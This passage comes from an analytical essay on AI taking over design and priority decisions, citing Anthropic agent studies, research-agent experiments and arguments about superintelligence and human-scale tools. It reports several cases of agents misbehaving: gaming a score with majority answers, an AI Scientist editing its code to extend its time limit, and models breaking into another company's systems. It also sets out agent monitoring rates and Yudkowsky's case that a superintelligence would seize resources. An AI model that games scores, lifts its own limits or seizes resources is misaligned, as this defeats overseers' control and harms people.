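These cases are also few and unusual. People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked and Lysenko because the result was a disaster, while thousands of government programmes that did moderately well get little attention. Wartime fear, oil prices, foreign hostility and dictatorship also affected the results, so nobody can say how much central direction contributed by itself.

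### How far the comparison carries

The planners in these cases were all human, which caused some of their difficulties. Gosplan had 700 specialists and no computers in the 1930s. A network that could redraw the whole plan overnight would not deliver it as late as September, and it could examine the Gorky timber petition without a meeting of three senior officials. It could also compare a factory's request for steel with its output, stocks and lorry journeys. To that extent, Soviet experience is poor evidence against a superintelligent planner.

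Polanyi objected to a single leader because one mind can follow only a little of the puzzle. That objection is also weaker against such a network, because each part might watch the others and act on what it saw, as Polanyi thought scientists should. The network could fund ten rival theories, as Groves funded rival plants. Whether it would is less certain, because copies of one model may share blind spots and a planner tends to back ideas it already favours.

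Other difficulties had less to do with human slowness. A finance minister blocked Glushkov's project and an army ended Beer's, in neither case because of a dispute about computing. A more capable system might persuade such opponents or, on Bostrom's account, overpower them. If it could do neither, its plans would depend on their consent, as Glushkov's did. A ministry that hid its factories from Gosplan would have the same reasons to hide them from a machine, at least until machines ran the ministry too.

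## Who decides what present AI systems design and study

People now leave much of their programming and AI research to AI agents, so researchers can check whether people who give up design decisions also give up decisions about priorities. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has unusually good records, but it also sells the systems it is measuring, and in several of its studies Claude did the scoring.

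### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

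This looks like the fourth position, in which people set goals and machines find the means. But the two categories don't quite match priorities and design. Anthropic counted choosing an approach as planning, although it is a design decision about how to reach a goal. People might have set nearly all the goals and left many of the approaches to Claude, in which case 70% understates their control over priorities. The average also weights every decision equally, whether it concerns a program's purpose or a menu's wording.

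Many priority decisions never appear in a session. If an accountant asks for a script because the finance director wants the monthly accounts sooner, the accountant gets credit for the director's choice. If the director wanted the script because a consultant's AI system had recommended it, the session would still count as planned by a person.

The sessions give some evidence that users who leave more of the planning to Claude also leave it more of the execution. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. This may be partly because users handed over the planning and checked in less often on tasks that mattered less to them.

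Knowing the subject made a bigger difference than knowing how to program. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was hard evidence, such as a passed test. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached it 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who has never programmed may know exactly which rules the accounts must follow and notice when the software breaks one. If so, people still contribute something to planning besides their authority. But a model rated both the expertise and the success, so users who merely sounded sure of themselves may have scored well on both.

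The study's largest omission is non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody is there to answer its questions. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People probably make the fewest decisions while the agent runs in this kind of use, though they may have made all the important ones when they set up the program.

### A quarter of one company's research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that found the standard American catalogue of about 1,000 jobs too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. The levels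 that matter most here are the top three:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | None |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | More than about 64% |
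| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, down to nothing at all | Less than 10% |

A person still writes the prompt at AL4, so the rise from under 1% to 26% is mainly a rise in design decisions made by AI systems. The scale is not well suited to detecting a change in who sets priorities, because its top level, AL5, requires a system to both choose the problem and deploy the solution without anybody's involvement. A system that chose every problem itself but asked permission before deploying anything would not reach AL5, even though people would have lost most of their influence over what it studied.

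Claude also did much of the rating, working from Slack messages and other internal records. These may leave out a decision that two people made over lunch, which would exaggerate Claude's share. They may also contain a plan that an employee posted but Claude wrote, which would understate it. A rise this large over six months is unlikely to come from such errors alone, but a difference like that between 26% and 20% deserves little weight.

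Supervision at AL4 can involve very little human review. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer review, and about 50 of those reached a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. They instead spent more time building tools to keep track of the agents. Hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and less on technical skill.

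These conditions make realistic the earlier example of the city council that approved plans without reading them. An employee who can't read everything has to choose what to read, and will often choose based on a summary an agent prepared.

In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for the part of that research that AI drove. Staff may give agents more of the safety work, so the higher figure is not evidence that agents prefer it.

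People are still arguing among themselves about how fast AI research should go, which is the field's broadest priority decision. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for an industry-wide slowdown and government regulation. President Trump rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia thought companies would pace themselves safely. OpenAI had already paused some training after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so people could still stop particular work when they chose to.

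According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the assessment as also concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the assessment partly on trust.

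### Choosing what to try next

A researcher who has a question must still decide which experiment to run, when to give up on an idea and which results to believe. These choices lie between design and setting priorities, because each is a means of answering the question, but together they determine where most of the time and computing power goes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's employees receive more open-ended work as they gain experience. A beginner might fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer might find out why a network slows down, and a senior one might decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude could do the first two kinds of work but was much weaker than people at choosing goals. When the goal was fixed, it could far outperform them. In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training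 program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step during research. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude made a poor choice about what to do next, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

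Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a model that wins 64% of these comparisons is not necessarily better than the researchers. Suppose a researcher picks a good next step 80% of the time and a model 64% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. If the model is tested only where the researcher chose badly, it will do better in 64% of cases, even though it chooses worse overall. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led nowhere, but had no results to reveal faults in the model's step, because nobody had carried it out.

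Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison with people, and uses it to compare models with one another. The test is more informative for that purpose because every model faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is a difference of about 17 of the 129 moments, so its exact size is uncertain.

### Whether human ideas still help

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* goes one step further by letting agents choose their own line of research within a problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI safety in the spring of 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a stand-in for this, the agents had to train a strong model using only the unreliable answers of a weak one. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.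 Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score),

where the best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the best possible score is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means getting 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means getting 79.4% right. Those were the best results of the people and the agents respectively. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods. The agents worked for 800 hours between them, at a cost of about $18,000, and were free to invent new methods.

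Wen and colleagues also varied how much guidance the agents received. Detailed instructions about how to work often made the results worse, but giving each agent a different starting direction made progress much faster. Agents that chose their own directions soon settled on the same few approaches, even though they could all see one another's results, as Polanyi thought scientists should. This supports the earlier worry that copies of one model would share blind spots. It also suggests that a central coordinator could play a modest but useful role by stopping everyone from trying the same thing.

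The results depended heavily on how the agents were scored. On a set of mathematics problems, agents discovered that the most common answer was often right, and choosing it raised their score without solving the problem the researchers cared about. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a full-sized Anthropic model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that the way they questioned the model was to blame, but they also note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had worked with. They expect people's main job in such research to become designing good measures. Designing a measure sets priorities, because agents this capable will pursue whatever it rewards.

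In August, Anthropic ran a larger experiment in which it asked AI research agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery, without making it much less capable overall. It also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests. The best of the agents' methods beat the humans' methods. The agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas instead of their own.

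This seems to conflict with the result from the spring, when a choice of directions did help. The earlier benefit may have come from spreading the agents out, with little depending on whether a person had thought of the directions. Eight hours may also have been too short for the human researchers to have their best ideas. Either way, the finding concerns ideas about how to reduce deception. People had already decided that deception mattered, chosen the public tests that would measure it, and set the condition about general ability. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of safety research is very hard, and the agents could work only on the parts that somebody had found a way to measure.

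### Two rejected papers

A test with no automatic score gave a very different result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the same questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were not yet public, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

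The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading records of the agents' work. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their automatic reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each run ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for AI models unspent.

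These are failures to set priorities within a project. The agents had promising ideas but did not spend their available money and time on them. In the spring experiment, Wen and colleagues let their agents submit as many attempts as they liked and scored each one. The agents writing papers got no such scores, so they had to judge for themselves which ideas deserved more time.

The sample is only two papers. The reviewers knew agents had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued that AI would remain a normal technology, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They recruited collaborators with different views, some of whom disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just become stuck on their first conclusions. One reader pointed out that the test measured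 the surrounding software as well as the model, because that software helped determine when an agent asked for a review or moved on. Better software might fix some of the failures without any change to the model.

Kirgis and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why such weaknesses could limit the pace of research. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

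1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Say that choosing a project takes a person one day and carrying it out takes nine. If agents carry it out 100 times faster, the total falls from ten days to 1.09, so the work as a whole is only about nine times faster.

By the same figures, the day a person spends choosing has gone from a tenth of the total time to 92% of it. A firm that wants to go faster can now gain almost nothing by improving its agents' coding, but a great deal by letting them choose. In Critch's production web, firms hand over investment decisions because the story requires it. Saving time gives them a motive to do so, provided that the agents choose nearly as well as people do, since a bad choice would save a day but waste all the work that follows.

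### When priorities shift without a decision

Priorities can also change while people keep every formal right to set them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group, their papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

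Hao and colleagues measured the range by converting papers into points in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and checking how far a sample spread out. They think AI draws researchers towards problems that already have plenty of data. A biologist choosing between a well-recorded protein and an obscure soil fungus will get more help from AI with the protein. Biologists who face such a choice therefore have good reason to pick the protein, and the fungus goes unstudied. This fits Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the available means.

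The narrowing is small, and its link to AI use is only a correlation. Scientists in data-rich fields may have taken up AI because it suited the topics they already studied. Studying fewer topics could even be an improvement if the neglected ones were unpromising. Most of the papers also predate current AI agents and used older methods such as image recognition. Agents could strengthen the narrowing, since they too do best where data are plentiful and success is easy to measure, or weaken it by making obscure subjects easier to study.

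Uneven results could also shift priorities inside a single organisation. Suppose a laboratory divides its agents' time equally between two kinds of research, but the agents finish twice as many projects in the kind where success is easier to measure. To get equal amounts of both, the laboratory would have to give the other kind two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, it will produce twice as much of the easily measured research, even though its managers wanted an equal mixture and nobody changed or overruled that decision.

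### Agents that pose their own questions

Some systems come up with the research question as well as the method. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes hypotheses, tests them on a computer and writes up the results. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. People had given the system the workshop's theme and chosen which three papers to submit. The system was also limited from the start to experiments that a computer could run by itself, which excluded most of science.

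*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system that generates hypotheses and devotes more computing power to those it rates highest. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, with any conditions, and can add ideas or criticisms along the way. Several agents propose and criticise hypotheses, then compare them in pairs and rate them with a points system like the one used in chess. The highest-rated hypotheses get longer debates and further refinement. When Google tested the system on a type of leukaemia, specialists chose which of its suggested drugs to test in the laboratory.

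A tournament of this kind seems to let the best idea win on its merits, but its rules also favour some kinds of research over others. A common method in machine learning, called successive halving, shows how. It gives every project a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the survivors and repeats. In this made-up case, four projects start with ten hours of computing each, the better two get 20 more, and the winner gets another 40:

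| Project | Score after 10 hours | Score after 30 hours | Score after 70 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster data loading | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Better prompts | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Cleaner training data | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| A new training method | 2 | 6 | 20 |

Faster loading and better prompts survive the first round, and better prompts win the second. The contest uses 120 hours and ends with a score of 9. The new training method would have reached 20, but it was eliminated after ten hours. Somebody with a hunch about it could have run it for the full 70 hours and had 50 left over. The agents competed fairly, but whoever set the first round at ten hours had in effect chosen to neglect slow research, probably without thinking of it as a decision about priorities.

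Such limits only work if the agents can't change them. An earlier version of Sakana's system, which Lu and colleagues described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), ran some experiments that exceeded the time its developers allowed. In some cases it tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The developers recommended running it in a closed environment, where it couldn't change the limit.

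## Whether human-scale technologies would be kept

In the city with the old water mains, the network planned to replace every hand-turned stopcock with a motorised valve. An intelligence vastly better at design than people would likewise have to choose whether to keep or replace almost everything they use. Its choice would depend on how many resources each tool took to keep and how much people's wishes still counted.

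### What it costs to fit machines to people

A car has a steering wheel, seats, windows and a heater because a person sits in it. Buildings are also designed around people. Suppose a warehouse has shelves 2 metres deep between aisles 3 metres wide, so that people can pass with trolleys. Shelves then fill 2 of every 5 metres of floor. Robots that needed only 1-metre aisles would raise this to 2 of every 3. If they could also stack goods 8 metres high, where people can reach only 2, the same floor would hold about 6.7 times as much.

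Keeping air breathable for people may also make machines less reliable. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed, nitrogen-filled container of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland. When the company raised it two years later, it reported that the servers had failed at an eighth of the rate of a matching group on land. The engineers suspected that the absence of oxygen, which corrodes parts, and of people, who knock into them, had helped.

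Human reaction time also limits how fast machines can work. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, and in that time a robot arm moving at 4 metres a second travels a metre. If somebody must be able to stop the arm within 10 centimetres, it can move at no more than 40 centimetres a second, even with brakes that stop it instantly.

Designing a machine around people takes extra space, energy and time, which makes sense only if a person has to use, enter or supervise it. A designer with nobody to serve could put those resources to another use, and instrumental convergence suggests that it would want to, whatever its goals. But many of the amounts are tiny, and a superintelligence could easily spare them. Anyone who argues that it would discard human-scale tools therefore has to explain why it wouldn't give up so little to keep them.

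### Designs that people cannot read

People can also keep using a technology after they stop understanding its design. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Linden, Hornby and colleagues, describes how they evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, in March 2006. Their program built each candidate antenna from simple commands, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning through a certain angle. It scored the candidates in a simulator, bred new ones from the best and repeated the process many times.

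The evolved antenna was a single bent wire with an "unusual organic looking structure". Linden and colleagues thought expert designers would be unlikely to produce such a design. It had fewer parts than the conventional antenna a contractor had designed, and it took about three person-months instead of five. On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones. When NASA changed the orbit, the team altered the scoring rule and had a new antenna in less than a month.

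The engineers still set the goal and chose the antenna's basic form. They ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to make accurately, so the limits of a human workshop helped shape the design. Probably nobody could have explained every bend, but the team could measure the antenna's performance in a test chamber and check it against the mission's requirements.

Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied AI to the design of wireless chips in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*. Engineers usually build such chips from familiar templates, which takes years of experience to do well. The researchers instead used inverse design, which starts from the desired performance and searches for a layout that delivers it. According to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, the method produces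 complex structures in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks. The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, told Wireless Design Online (2025) that "humans cannot really understand" the structures, "but they can work better".

The layouts may become even harder to follow. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a method that uses several of a chip's metal layers, where the earlier work used one. It uses guided random search, with no neural network or training data, and the chips are smaller and perform better. Phone users lose nothing, since they could never read the old circuits either, but engineers who have to find a fault or adapt a chip for a new purpose may find their work much harder.

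The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. Alpöge (2026) wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

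People could still confirm that the proof was correct. A small program called a kernel tests each step against a few logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within a day.

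People had to read the formal statement because a proof kernel can't check whether a theorem is the intended one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, set out the five formal theorems and explained why they match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form. Nobody had to read the other 17 million lines. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, called the proof extremely likely to be correct and added that no human yet understood it.

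Some of the obscurity was avoidable. Alpöge conceded that the code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Volunteers who tried deleting unused parts could cut it by only about 8%, but on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted two versions that Claude had rewritten. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, and the readable one, which comes with guides for human readers, has about 300,000. The readable version is thus roughly four times as long, a drawback much like that of the wide aisles in the warehouse.

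People can read the code but do not yet understand the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument as 14 components and links them to the code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two fuller accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that were written with substantial help from AI and have not yet had a full independent human review.

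Few technologies can be checked the way a computer checks that a theorem follows from its axioms. No equivalent check can show that a drug is safe in pregnancy or that a dam will survive an earthquake nobody has modelled. Where tests are slow or incomplete, a design that people can understand gives them another chance to find a mistake.

### Reasons to keep tools for people

The simplest reason to keep human-scale tools is that people would still be using them. Someone who chops onions needs a knife with a handle, and a superior intelligence that wanted to help would design a better handle. It might even invent more of the tools Schumacher hoped for, such as a village pump that anyone could repair with one spanner.

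Hand tools also work when networks fail, though this isn't always worth the money. Suppose a city of 100,000 houses can keep its stopcocks for an extra $20 each, or $50,000 a year over 40 years. Each year one house in a hundred has a burst pipe, and a burst that nobody can shut off does $10,000 of extra damage. If the network is down one day a year, about 2.7 bursts will happen that day, so the stopcocks prevent about $27,000 of damage a year. That is less than they cost, so on these figures the city should remove them.

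But pipes may burst at the same time as the network fails. In February 2021, a freeze in Texas left millions of homes without power and burst pipes across the state. If one such freeze every ten years burst 1,000 of the city's pipes while the network was down, the stopcocks would prevent an average of $1 million of damage a year, twenty times their cost.

A better network would fail less often, and it could give every motorised valve a battery. A hand-turned valve would still have the advantage of failing for different reasons, and it would work without permission from whoever ran the network. But it is useful only if the resident knows where it is and somebody has turned it recently enough to stop it seizing up.

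Existing tools also have the advantage of already being in place. If a motorised valve costs $150 to fit and saves $5 of water a year, it takes 30 years to pay for itself. This advantage might not last, because a network that was very good at making and installing things could cut the cost to $15, and the valve would then pay for itself in three years.

None of these reasons applies to a tool that is worse in every practical way. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers why people might still want such a tool. He imagines a "solved world" where machines can do everything that needs doing. People there would not have to work, and many of their other activities would also lose their practical purpose. Nobody would need to exercise for their health if a pill had the same effect, or to go shopping if a machine could predict their tastes better than they could. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy".

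Bostrom still finds reasons for people to make an effort. They may enjoy an activity for its own sake, or they can set themselves goals that only their own efforts can meet, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Customs and relationships may also require a person to do something personally. For example, a child may want a parent to read the bedtime story, however well a machine reads. People who make pots by hand for reasons like these will need tools such as a potter's wheel.

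Mathematicians are already reacting this way to the Riemann proof. Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, although computers have already verified it. The Association for Human Mathematics has objected to presenting such results as advances for the discipline, ENTER.CO reports, while other researchers dismissed the protest as professional self-interest.

Bostrom's reasons might keep a tool available to enthusiasts but not in general use, since a few thousand potter's wheels could be enough for everyone who wanted one. They are also human reasons, so a superintelligence would act on them only if it cared what people wanted or if people still controlled some of the resources.

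### Whether people could pay their way

People might be able to trade with a superintelligence that did not care about them. Economists have known since the early nineteenth century that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. This is the principle of comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to AI: Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines a fixed amount of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same time. If we add that this person would produce only $50 as an engineer, the possibilities are:

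| Who does what for an hour | Value from the AI | Value from the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, person as engineer | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI as engineer, person as doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

If the AI is five times as good as a person at medicine but 40 times as good at engineering, it makes sense to leave medicine to the person. The doctor would then need a consulting room, instruments and records suited to humans. Trade between them would therefore preserve some human-scale technology along with the doctor's job.

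Smith's argument works because computing power is limited and people don't need it to think. Smith thinks cheaper AI would not change the conclusion, since a richer economy would find ever more valuable things for AI to do. Energy is different because people and machines both need it. Smith concedes that if making more AI took only energy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent that, and thinks the difficulty of making chips will limit AI in any case. In a preface to a 2026 repost, Smith favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need, so by then the argument relies on law for much of the protection.

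*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the model's simplifying assumptions stop holding when AI becomes strong enough. One weakness of the model is that a person can have a comparative advantage and still starve, because, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, nothing in the principle keeps wages above what people need to live on.

Yudkowsky developed this objection later in 2024, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does:

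| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

When they trade, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. This saves work for both, but it saves Freedonia only one hour. If Freedonia could make hot dogs in a fifth less time on Sylvania's pastures, it could make everything itself in 22.4 hours. It would then do better to seize the land than to trade, as long as the seizure took less than 2.6 hours of work. The usual calculation leaves out seizure because it is based on the assumption that the Sylvanians will stay where they are.

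Suppose a field that turns 0.5% of its sunlight into food feeds one adult, whose body runs on about 100 watts. Solar panels that convert 20% would get 40 times as much energy from the same field, or 96 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is worth $9.60, and a doctor who earns $200 an hour can easily outbid the machines for the field. If the machines' demand raised the price to $20 a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth $1,920 a day, more than the $1,600 the doctor could earn in eight hours. The doctor's pay might rise as well, as Smith expects, but it would have to keep up with the price of energy.

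Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Yudkowsky denies that a superintelligence would leave people a little sunlight just because it had plenty elsewhere. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to anyone who wanted it, but he doesn't, because he has no wish to. By the same figures, a superintelligence that did care about people would need to give up very little of the Sun's light to keep them. According to MIRI, 800 gigawatts would run every living human body. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food in fields takes far more.

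The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky's evidence includes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a set task, but weak evidence that a system would want a star's entire output. His better argument is commercial. If a company's AI were content with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another AI.

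People might want the Sun's energy for themselves. *On eating the Sun* describes the Sun as by far the best nearby source of the mass and energy needed for computers. A commenter on the essay replied that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that humanity, if it remained in power, probably would not dismantle the Sun.

### In use, in reserve or gone

Human-scale tools such as kitchen taps, pianos and bicycles would probably stay in general use where people still wanted to do the activity themselves and could get what they wanted through money, votes or a system that cared about them. Tools that people merely put up with would fall out of use as soon as something easier was available.

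Other tools would stay in reserve if machines did the everyday work but a breakdown would be dangerous. Somebody would have to keep paying for spare parts and practice in years when nothing went wrong. The stopcock would be one of these tools if freezes and network failures tend to happen together. A planner that had to minimise each year's spending would neglect it, since doing so would cause little harm in nine years out of ten.

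Tools made for people would disappear where nobody had to use, enter or repair the equipment. This could happen even under a system that served people perfectly, since few residents would miss the handwheels and painted gauges in a pumping station that no one visited. But taps and stopcocks would disappear too if whoever controlled the resources did not care what people wanted, and people could not earn enough to keep their land and energy. Such a system would not spend even the few resources a tap requires, because it would gain nothing by doing so.

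## What happened to older technologies when better ones arrived

People have often had to choose between old tools and better new ones, so the history of those choices is a test of whether stopcocks, kitchen taps and potter's wheels would last. The results differ greatly depending on whether one counts inventions or the tools people use.

### Horses at war

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that histories of technology focus on when people invented things and neglect what they kept using. A 2007 review in the *London Review of Books* calls the horse perhaps his most surprising example. Hitler's army marched on Moscow with many more horses than Napoleon's had, and in 1945, about sixty years after the first petrol cars, the German army still had 1.2 million of them.

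Armies kept using horses after lorries arrived because lorries were too scarce or couldn't do the whole job. Germany was short of lorries and fuel. The United States had plenty of both, but Shapin's *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology* reports that one American mountain division used more than ten thousand horses and mules in Italy, presumably because lorries couldn't climb the tracks. A network that was vastly better at designing and making things would weaken both reasons for keeping an older technology.

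A superior intelligence might also improve old technologies. Computer analysis of how wheels meet rails has cut the fuel and running costs of trains, which still use track much like that of the 1890s. But confidence in future inventions can harm a technology that people still need. In the 1950s Lord Cherwell, who had advised Churchill, successfully argued against modernising Britain's railways because helicopters and other transport would make them less important. A planner that expected to invent something better could likewise stop maintaining the stopcocks before their replacement was reliable.

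### Still made somewhere

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further than Edgerton in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011) quotes his claim that "there is no species of technology that's gone globally extinct". In his view, someone somewhere still makes new copies of every kind of tool.

In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Kelly recounts how the radio journalist Robert Krulwich bet that he could disprove the claim in the title. Krulwich looked up six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue and found that manufacturers still made every one. He then asked listeners for suggestions and chose three: a spiked bridge that Roman sailors dropped onto enemy ships, the magnetic memory cores of early computers, and radium suppositories. Kelly answered with ships' gangplanks, ferrite cores for other uses, and modern radiation devices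 for the rectum. Krulwich conceded, though Kelly admitted that the dispute might be "a game of semantics". Under a definition broad enough to count a gangplank as a Roman boarding bridge, very little can go extinct.

Even on a stricter definition, Kelly's test gives one hobbyist's workshop the same weight as an industry. A stopcock that an enthusiast makes on another continent doesn't help a resident with a burst pipe. To judge whether a tool still matters, we need to know how many people use it, what they use it for, and whether they could do without it.

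### Horses on American farms

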